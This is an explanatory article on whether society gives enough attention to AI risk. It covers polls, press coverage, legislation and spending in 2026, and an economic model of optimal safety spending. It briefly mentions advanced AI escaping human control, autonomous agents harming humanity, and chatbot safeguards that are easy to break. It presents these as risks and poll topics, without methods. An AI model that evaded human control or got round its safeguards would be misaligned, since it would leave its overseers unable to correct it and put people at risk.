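# Whether society pays enough attention to AI risk, and how to set norms if it does not

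## What is meant by attention, norms and AI risk

Attention to AI risk is the share of a society's time, money and political effort that goes into preventing large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, company executives, politicians and campaigners disagree about whether that share is too small, too large or about right. Those who think it is too small also disagree about which norms, or rules of conduct, to ask of the companies that build the most capable systems and the governments that oversee them when most people are focused on other things.

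AI risk here means the chance of large-scale harm from advanced AI, up to the loss of human control over AI systems or the extinction of humanity. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement by 28 countries and the European Union, says such harm could occur if people deliberately misuse a powerful system, or if developers lose control of one that does not behave as humans intended (the problem of "alignment"). *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, adds harms for which no single institution is mainly responsible.

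Job losses, faked videos and higher electricity bills around data centres are also harms, but they are not AI risk in this sense, and many people care about them more. The distinction matters for measurement because a voter who tells a pollster that she worries about "AI" may be thinking of her job, her power bill or the end of the world.

### Five senses of attention

The word "attention" covers at least five things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

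Concern is the share of people who say a risk worries them, and one person can worry about AI, crime, pandemics and the price of food all at once. Salience is how high people rank an issue when they have to choose between issues. *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (PBS News, 2026) reports that in the US midterm elections of November 2026, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

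Agenda attention is the time that legislatures, agencies and the press give to an issue. It can be much higher than salience, because politicians and editors take up subjects that voters do not yet rank among their top concerns. The libertarian Cato Institute noted in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) that US state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills over two legislative sessions. Most agenda attention creates no obligations, and a bill does so only if it becomes law.

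Money and staff include research grants, safety teams, and government institutes with people who can test a model. Total spending is a poor guide because some of it funds efforts to weaken oversight. *Data centres to deepfakes* (Birnbaum and Allison) described how technology billionaires put hundreds of millions of dollars into the 2026 elections to elect candidates who favour looser oversight of AI. Finally, binding action means laws and enforceable rules that a developer must obey even when doing so is expensive, which excludes voluntary pledges, however many companies sign them.

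A society can be highly concerned about AI yet take little binding action, as the United States in November 2026 shows. In the AP Voter Poll results reported in Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026), about six in ten midterm voters said that AI will do more to hurt society, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote. In an October poll that the Cato Institute cites, fewer than 1% named AI and data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote for Congress. President Trump had refused to write stricter federal oversight into law, and the country had no federal framework for AI. Two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether Americans are paying attention, if one judges by public concern and the other by legislation.

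### What a norm is and how norms form

A norm is a shared expectation about how developers or governments should act, whether or not a law backs it. If a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities because its own staff insist on it, the testing is company policy. It becomes a norm once rivals, officials and customers expect every company to run such tests and think worse of one that skips them. A law can also exist without a norm of strictly obeying it, as on a road where nearly everyone drives a little above the speed limit.

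One of the three main ways norms form is through formal authority, when a parliament or agency writes a rule and punishes those who break it. The main example for AI is the European Union's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and is the world's first comprehensive AI law, according to *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2025).

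Norms also come from informal institutions such as universities, scientific journals, professional societies and industry groups, which can propose codes of behaviour but cannot enforce them outside their own organisations. Within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, for example, several large scientific publishers ruled that a chatbot cannot be an author because an author has to answer for the work. These institutions watch each other closely, so they often adopt the standard of whichever one moved first or has the most prestige, possibly without anyone having compared it with the alternatives.

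Something similar happened among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI promised to write and follow safety frameworks that would keep the risks of their systems tolerable. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, these commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The new international expectation was therefore modelled on the work of some of the companies it was meant to restrain.

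The remaining way for a norm to form is from the bottom up, with nobody in charge. People who want to get along with their neighbours copy them, and in time a whole population shakes hands, wears ties to funerals or uses the same word for the same thing. Models, laboratory experiments and records of language change suggest that this happens in two phases. At first, possibly for a long time, several conventions compete and the most common one changes often. Then chance fluctuations favour one convention, and it takes over very quickly. It need not be the best one, since moderate differences in quality seem to have little influence on the outcome.

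Once a norm of this sort is in place, it is hard to change, because each person does best by complying as long as everyone else does. A committed minority can still overturn it by reaching a critical mass, which was about 25% of the group in laboratory experiments and is lower in some models. That figure is not a safe guide for AI companies. Participants in the experiments were coordinating on names and gave up little by switching, whereas a developer that holds back a model while its rivals do not may lose customers, staff and investors. Norms among AI companies would probably still follow the same pattern of long apparent stability and then a quick change that few people expected.

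### Why AI may outpace the process

Each of these routes takes time, and AI may advance too quickly for them. Legislators need some idea of what they are regulating, but the governments at Bletchley acknowledged that the capabilities of the most advanced models are "not fully understood" and so hard to predict. Much of the relevant research is done in private by companies that have a stake in the rules and know more than the people writing them. Software also crosses borders more easily than most things that governments try to control.

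Legislating early can keep a law from missing the technology it is meant to govern, but it can also fix the wrong rule in place for a generation. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, known as the "Red Flag Act", limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. It also required a crew of three, one of whom walked 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament did not repeal it until 1896.

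Informal institutions are quicker, as the publishers' ruling on chatbots showed, but they tend to write rules for current tools, and the rules become outdated as fast as the tools do. Bottom-up norms have a different weakness, because they depend on people meeting the same situation repeatedly and adjusting to what happened last time. That works for table manners and, after many deaths, for road safety, but not for irreversible harms, where the norm has to exist before it is first needed.

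Norms may still come in time, since conventions sometimes change within months and a frightening incident can prompt a legislature to act faster. But the argument gives a reason not to assume that society will adjust to AI as it did to cars.

### From specialist worry to election issue

People worried about AI before it existed. *TASRA* traces the concern to fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, and then to the computer scientists Alan Turing in 1951 and Norbert Wiener in 1960. Wiener thought the danger was that it is difficult to give a machine the purpose people really want it to have. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good raised the possibility that machines could improve themselves until humans lose control. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and especially the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom with bringing the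 subject into the mainstream media. The timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) shows the subject gaining institutional support, with a Cambridge research centre on existential risk in 2012, Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* in 2014, and then an open letter from AI experts and a gift of $10 million from Elon Musk for research.

Even so, the field stayed small. In June 2020, the research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reported that no known earlier technical agenda had discussed the extinction risk from AI at length. It attributed the reluctance to discuss this risk partly to science fiction, which had made the topic popular but embarrassing for some academics. A year later, AI safety still had no independent conference, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021).

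That changed in 2023. In March, Musk and many people working in AI signed a letter asking for a pause in development, and two months later a second group signed the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation (Los Angeles Times, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology*, 2023). They held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

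The sentence was meant to make it common knowledge that serious people shared the worry, and to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme. The organisers stated the second hope in their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*. The sentence itself contained no probability, date or policy. In the terms set out above, it was a demand for salience more than for concern, because calling something a global priority ranks it against other issues.

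Critics attacked that ranking. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), published the day the statement appeared, agreed that extinction risk had gone "mainstream" that year, but argued that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. People also disputed who spoke for the field. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the warning as the view of "scientists and experts", and *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) objects that his response glossed over deep divisions among AI researchers.

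In November 2023 the United Kingdom convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls "the first of its kind". The United States and China both joined the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Its operative verbs are "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and it placed no binding duty on anyone. At the Seoul summit six months later, companies made voluntary commitments, but China did not sign that summit's declaration. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) also credits the summits with producing an international scientific report on AI safety and setting an example for national AI safety institutes.

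By the Paris summit in February 2025, the mood had turned toward competitiveness. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He spoke about AI opportunity instead. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, promised to cut red tape. More than 60 nations, including China, signed the closing document, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government announced that it was renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with a stronger focus on crime and national security. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes the renaming and the EU's decision to scale back its planned AI Liability Directive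 as part of the same shift.

The AI summits have continued. New Delhi hosted one in February 2026, Geneva will host the next in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) and NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Their titles changed from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi. This change somewhat exaggerates the retreat from safety, since the New Delhi declaration still strongly emphasized safety and regulation, according to NDTV's *Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit*.

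While governments' concern was cooling, the American public was growing more alarmed about AI. In 2026, developers disclosed serious security incidents involving their own systems, and AI became an election issue. World Journal's *選民對AI焦慮成候選人聚焦政見 關注度勝以色列、種族主義* relayed a *Washington Post* analysis of 1,200 campaign websites, which found AI or data centres at issue in nearly 40% of races, more than Israel or racism. But the candidates were mostly responding to fears about jobs, electricity, water and corporate power, and AI risk in the narrower sense got less attention. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) quoted an analyst in March who expected AI to be "background music" that amplified worries about the economy, and that forecast held up fairly well. The closest thing to a vote on AI itself was a set of local measures to restrict data centres.

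### Two questions

Any answer to whether AI risk now gets enough attention needs an adequacy standard, which is a stated test of how much attention is enough. It also needs to specify the kind of attention being judged, because a person can consistently believe that the public is worried enough and that the law does far too little.

People who think society pays too little attention to AI risk must also decide what norms to try to set for developers and governments. Some favour an incremental approach, in which they start from current norms, ask for slightly stricter ones, and tighten them as support grows. Others favour a better-norms approach, in which they work out what an adequately attentive society would expect of its AI developers, plan and speak on that basis, and ask everyone else to adopt the same expectations.

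## How the public, the press and governments divide their attention

A legislature has a limited number of sitting days, a front page holds a handful of stories, and few voters follow more than a few problems closely. Political scientists therefore describe issues as competing for limited attention, with one often rising by pushing another down. AI became one of these issues late, and the best-known accounts of how issues compete come from studies of elections, pollution and public budgets.

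### How issues win and lose attention

During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. They compared the answers with how prominently those voters' newspapers, magazines and television networks covered each issue. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.97 for major stories. McCombs and Shaw called the effect agenda-setting, meaning that the press influences which issues people think about, even if it may not change their opinions on those issues. The correlation does not prove that coverage shaped voters' priorities, since editors also print what readers already care about. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder later answered that objection with experiments in which volunteers watched altered evening newscasts for a week. Viewers who saw extra stories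 about a problem, such as weak national defence, came to rank it as more important than viewers who did not.

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem tends to rise and fall. Specialists know about the problem before the public does. A dramatic event then alarms people, who are at first confident that someone can solve it. Gradually they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. They become discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another issue. Interest stays above its original level because the agencies and programmes created during the enthusiastic stage keep working, and it can rise sharply again.

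The AI summits fit this pattern fairly well up to 2025, with alarm at Bletchley, talk of costs and competitiveness in Paris, and safety institutes that remained after the alarm faded. The renewed alarm of 2026 fits less well, since Downs expected only sporadic revivals. He also thought the cycle was most likely for problems that do not directly harm most people. AI risk is an extreme case because its worst harms have not yet happened.

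Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner explain in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) why governments tend to do very little about a problem for years and then a great deal at once. A government can handle many problems at once by leaving each to a specialised committee or agency, but a large change of policy normally needs the attention of top leaders, who can deal with only a few subjects at a time. Until a problem reaches them, the specialists make small adjustments while the warning signs accumulate. Rules that require the agreement of two chambers or a president delay change further. When the pressure for change is strong enough to overcome these obstacles, leaders turn to the problem suddenly, and they may do more than the latest news would justify because they are also reacting to what they had ignored.

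Their main evidence is the pattern of budget changes. If a government responded in proportion to many independent signals, the yearly percentage changes in its spending programmes would roughly follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. Jones and Baumgartner found that US federal budgets since the Second World War show a different pattern: a great many tiny changes, few moderate ones, and far more very large ones than a normal curve would predict. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 3 for a normal curve and far higher for the budget figures. The pattern is weaker for congressional hearings, which are easy to hold, and strongest for budgets, where many people can block a change. On this account, AI should appear in hearings and bills well before it appears in spending or binding rules, as it has so far in the United States.

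### Concern in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". These figures come from an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September (margin of error: 2.9 percentage points) and reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

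Quinnipiac University asked about extinction more directly in its poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. In that poll, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, which together make up the 73% in its headline. The sample was 1,202 people, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. When respondents had to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Both are AI risk in the sense used here, but they call for different policies, because limiting who may use the strongest models does little about a model that its own developer cannot control.

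The polling firm Public First, working for Politico, put a similar question to 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. It also reports that 48% would pause AI development and 31% would continue it. The Blaze is a conservative outlet, but the progressive site Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* gave the same totals. Current and former employees of Anthropic had just warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace. This timing probably affected the answers, since the subject was at the top of the news, which is when agenda-setting should have its largest effect.

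This concern extends beyond the United States. Public First ran the same survey in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. Between 55% and 65% of respondents in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to the Ukrainian outlet IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). An average of 12% thought this almost certain, compared with 17% of Americans. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Majorities in several of the countries would accept falling behind other nations if that meant developing AI more safely. Almost half of Trump's voters said instead that the United States must not fall behind, even if keeping its lead means taking risks.

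### Salience in the same year

Far fewer people pick AI as a concern when it has to compete with other issues. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all respondents put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely and still left AI out of their top two.

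Voters who think AI will probably end the human race are hardly more likely than other voters to rank it among their top two issues. If 27% of voters expect extinction and 25% expect it without ranking AI in their top two, then only about 2% both expect extinction and rank AI that high, or roughly one in 14 of those who expect extinction. Another 4% of voters rank AI in their top two without expecting extinction, or about one in 18 of the remaining 73%. Rounding could account for the difference.

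Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reported a much higher figure, using a less demanding question. Registered voters could call as many issues as they liked "very important" to their midterm vote, and 44% said so of AI. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, far behind the economy (84%), democracy (73%) and healthcare (68%). Democratic voters were more likely than Republican voters to call it very important (54% to 34%). Before the election, AP-NORC asked voters what the next Congress should make a high priority. About four in ten chose new laws on AI, compared with eight in ten for lowering the cost of living, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*.

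Across these polls and two results from the previous section, the share falls as the test gets stricter. The wordings below are paraphrases, and the samples and months differ.

| Question to US voters in 2026 | Share choosing AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI very important to your vote? | 44% | Pew Research Center |
| Should AI laws be a high priority for the next Congress? | about 40% | National Herald |
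| Was AI a crucial factor in your vote? | about 25% | AP Voter Poll |
| Is AI one of your two top issues? | 6% | Jain |
| Which one issue matters most to your vote for Congress? | under 1% | October poll that the Cato Institute cites |

Pew also asked voters an open-ended question about what they most wanted candidates to discuss. According to Financial Express' *US midterms 2026* (2026), 29% named the economy and 9% named government ethics, the next most common answer, so at most 9% can have named AI.

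AI may be a low but rising public concern. David Shor's firm Blue Rose Research ranked it 29th of 39 issues, and it had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI had overtaken guns, abortion and climate change. In Pew's polling, guns and abortion are still one or two points ahead, a difference too small to mean much, and both pollsters put AI in the lower half of the list. The main evidence that AI ranks higher is a September poll by Emerson. The Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena's *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai* lists AI regulation among the leading influences on votes in that poll, along with the Iran war, jobs, tariffs, petrol prices and immigration. But people who are thinking about jobs or data centres may also choose an item about regulating AI, and the same may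 be true of most of the other questions in the table.

### How much of the gap comes from the questions

Part of the gap between concern and salience comes from how pollsters ask about AI. A question about concern names the danger without requiring a trade-off. Few people will tell an interviewer that they are unconcerned about human survival. In a ranking question, respondents must weigh AI against things like rent and petrol, and in an open question they must think of AI unprompted. AP-NORC's two autumn surveys show the difference. About 80% of adults called human control of AI highly important when the alternatives were other goals for AI policy, but only about 40% of voters gave AI laws high priority when the alternatives included the cost of living and a war.

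Vague answer categories also inflate the headline numbers. "Moderate risk" has no number attached, so one person may choose it at a 2% chance of extinction and another at 30%. Excluding the "moderate" answers lowers Politico's figure from 63% to 37%, and excluding the "somewhat concerned" lowers Quinnipiac's from 73% to 38%. The two lower figures nearly agree, and they are closer to the 27% in The Argument's poll who called extinction likely. A fair reading is that between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans took the possibility of extinction seriously in 2026, and that many more were uneasy about it.

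Wording has a still larger effect on support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, asked US adults about an immediate pause "until safety is proven" and found nearly 65% in favour. Politico's question gave an argument for each side, setting lower risk against significant benefits, and found 48% in favour. When Quinnipiac included a middle option, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports in its headline that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute's figure, the highest for stopping, is from October 2025, before the year's most alarming news.

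The wish for a slower pace varies much less with question wording. The Pew Research Center chart *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives February results for a question that added "not sure" as an option. Although 16% chose it, 63% still chose "too quickly", almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. The extra option seems to have drawn people mainly from the other answers, since only 19% called the pace about right and 2% too slow. Results by party and age are less consistent. About half of Republicans in the AP-NORC survey thought AI was developing too fast, but YouGov (2026) found 66% around the start of June. The two surveys also differ on whether younger or older people are more worried.

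Better questions would narrow the gap but not close it, partly because the risks seem remote from people's own lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a March Quinnipiac poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier. If most people think job losses will happen to somebody else, they probably find extinction even harder to connect to their own lives. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs explain their poll in much the same way, and Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make voters rank AI higher.

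Another reason is that voters may see nothing useful they can do about their worry. Ortutay and Sanders quote a Minnesota truck driver who mentioned the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI. An issue can hardly decide a person's vote when the candidates seem equally bad on it, so election polls may understate how much AI matters to people. But the polls still reflect the pressure that politicians feel, and in 2026 politicians had little reason to fear losing votes for ignoring AI risk.

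### What the press covers

If the press helps to set the public agenda, it matters which AI harms it covers. The most detailed count of this coverage is in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which used English-language articles published in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers began with more than 900,000 links, removed press-release and aggregator sites, and were able to download 31,252 articles. A language model, GPT-4o, identified 12,385 articles that described a negative impact of AI and sorted the impacts into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. On a test sample of 300 impacts, the model's labels agreed well with the researchers' own, with an F1 score of 0.90 out of 1 (the score reflects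 both missed cases and false alarms).

The table gives the share of each country's articles that mention four of the categories. One article can count in several.

| Type of harm | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3% | 36.8% | 28.9% | 34.5% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 38.0% | 34.5% | 38.6% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
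| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 15.4% | 18.9% |

Inequality, jobs and the environment formed the largest category of coverage in the United States and South Africa, while misuse was the largest in the other four countries, though only narrowly in Britain. The category closest to the loss of control, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", had its highest shares in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%). It also covers systems that do not work well, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. The misuse category is just as mixed, covering disinformation and political manipulation as well as the use of AI to make weapons. In left-wing US outlets, the researchers found very few articles about AI helping terrorists to make biological weapons. The share of coverage that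 concerned AI risk in the strict sense was therefore smaller than either category suggests, though the study cannot show by how much.

Coverage of AI harms differed more by political leaning within the United States than by nationality between most of the countries. Using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, Allaham and colleagues found that 25.7% of articles from right-wing outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental harm, compared with 36.7% on the left and 40.2% in the centre-right press. Right-wing outlets most often covered malicious use (43.1%, compared with 36.2% on the left) and discrimination (36.1%, compared with 24.9%).

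Left-wing and right-wing outlets often meant different things by the same harm, so these figures are easy to misread. A right-wing article on discrimination might complain that Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers as people of colour, while a left-wing one might describe a mortgage algorithm that rejected applicants of colour. On system safety, left-wing outlets wrote more about unreliable products, while right-wing outlets focused more on extinction and the loss of control over civilisation. This last contrast rests on examples the researchers chose, and right-wing outlets supplied only 5.8% of the American articles, or fewer than 500. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that extinction is mainly a left-wing worry in the United States. In Politico's poll, 17% of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

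The American press and the public rank AI topics in a similar order, with livelihoods ahead of loss of control over AI. This fits McCombs and Shaw's theory that news coverage influences which issues the public considers important, but it would also happen if editors followed their readers. The sample leaves out most paywalled articles and ends in October 2024, so it cannot show how coverage changed when developers began to disclose serious incidents in 2026.

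### What legislatures count

AI is now on governments' agendas. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose by 21.3% between 2023 and 2024, and had grown ninefold since 2016. In 2024, US federal agencies introduced 59 AI-related regulations, more than twice as many as the year before, and states passed 131 AI laws, up from 49. The Cato Institute's count of roughly a thousand state bills suggests that the growth continued.

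Such totals measure attention to AI much better than attention to AI risk. A mention can be a passing remark or the subject of a whole debate, and a law against faked election videos counts the same as one that regulates the most powerful models. A count of bills also gives a minor bill the same weight as Senator Bernie Sanders's September 2026 proposal to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

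Events in the autumn of 2026 also showed how little room there is at the top of the political agenda. Common Dreams described a Washington forum on AI headlined by Sanders and Steve Bannon, the far-right former adviser to Trump. Sanders complained there that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. In Europe, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, invited the leading AI companies to talks about the pace of development. This was a public change of course since, as Digi24 pointed out, the European Union had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up in AI. Neither event imposed a new duty on developers, which fits Jones and Baumgartner's work on friction in government, since talk is the form of government attention that meets the least of it.

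### Money and staff

Spending shows what an institution will give up for an issue, and institutions spend far less on AI risk than on AI development. In March 2026, according to Birnbaum, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure that year, or about $74 million an hour. They have since raised their plans.

Public AI safety bodies started with far less. The British government gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American equivalent. At their planned 2026 rate, the four companies would spend the British sum in under two hours and the American one in about eight minutes. These are starting budgets, not current ones, but even ten times as much would be far less than the companies plan to spend.

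The comparison exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because data centres are expensive while safety researchers mostly need salaries and some computing power. Shares of research and staff are a better guide, but they are also small. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated in 2024 that safety accounted for about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy. He had estimated about 400 in 2022. The article and staff estimates both depend heavily on what counts as safety, since making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, may reduce a risk, improve a product or do both.

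The most useful figure would be the share of its resources that each frontier developer spends on safety, but companies do not publish it in a form that outsiders can compare. OpenAI gave a rare figure in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Companies do not have to report such spending, so outsiders could not check from public accounts how much of the promised computing power the team had received.

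### What nobody measures

Some of the most useful numbers, those that show which AI harms get attention, do not seem to exist. Pollsters rarely ask people who call AI important which harm they have in mind, so we can't tell how much of Pew's 44% reflects concern about extinction. Counts of legislation don't separate the harms either. The standard database of congressional hearings, which Baumgartner and Jones began, uses some 20 major policy topics that they designed long before AI was a political issue. No regular series separates hearings on the loss of control from hearings on deepfakes, chips or data centres.

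Attention inside governments is even harder to observe. There is little public record of what ministers are briefed on, how many hours senior officials spend on a subject or how good a country's emergency plans are, though these may matter more in a crisis than a large number of bills. Most of the evidence also comes from the United States and a few other democracies. Public First's six-country survey and the press study by Allaham and colleagues both leave out China, although any international norm would have to cover some Chinese companies.

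## Standards for judging whether attention is adequate

Judging whether AI risk gets enough attention requires a standard as well as these figures. If about 2% of AI research articles concern safety, calling that share too low requires a reason it should be higher, and people give different reasons. Some multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the harm it would do. Others compare AI with nuclear power, name a share of research budgets that should go to safety, or appeal to what voters want. Still others ask whether safeguards will be ready in time, or whether institutions respond when the evidence changes. A society can meet some of these standards while failing others.

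### Expected loss

Governments already put a price on reducing the risk of death. When a US agency decides whether a road barrier or a pollution rule is worth its cost, it values each death the measure would prevent at about $10 million. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life and estimate it largely from ordinary choices, such as how much extra pay workers want for slightly more dangerous jobs.

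In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this $10 million value of a life to AI. If advanced AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, removing that chance is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so by this reasoning Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's output. The sum is large because it pays for decades of remaining life, and people could spread the payments. Over ten years it comes to $10,000 per person a year, or about 12% of GDP.

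This assumes that the spending removes the whole risk. If it can remove only half, the benefit falls to $50,000 a person. If it can remove a tenth, the benefit is $10,000, or about 1.2% of GDP a year for ten years. A programme that removes a hundredth of the risk is worth $1,000 a person, or $100 a year over the same period, and is justified only if it costs less than that. For some 340 million Americans, $100 each comes to $34 billion a year, compared with the $10 million or less that Congress first gave the US safety institute.

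Jones then built a model in which people divide their income for ten years between consumption and safety, after which the catastrophe either happens or does not. They care only about their own lives and give future generations no weight. Without any spending, the risk is 1%. Half of it is impossible to remove at any price. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and spending another year's GDP would remove half of what then remained. After spending equal to *f* years of GDP, therefore:

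remaining risk = 1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^*f*)

People should keep spending until another dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. With these baseline values, spending reaches that point at 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the best level of spending.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
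| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk is 0.1% | 0 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| Spending can remove at most a tenth of the risk | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Future people count as much as one extra present-day population | 29.5 |

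Optimal spending drops to zero abruptly. In the baseline, by Jones's approximation, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If spending is five times less effective, the first dollar buys only 60 cents' worth, so the best choice is to spend nothing. If only the initial risk differs from the baseline, the first dollar breaks even at a risk of roughly 0.3%. AI researchers in a survey Jones cites gave far higher estimates, with a median of 5% or 10% depending on the question.

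Since nobody knows the right values, he ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0% to 2% and the removable share of that risk from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but nearly all the results supported either a very large effort or none. A third of the simulations gave zero, 65% gave at least 1% of GDP, and fewer than 2% fell in between.

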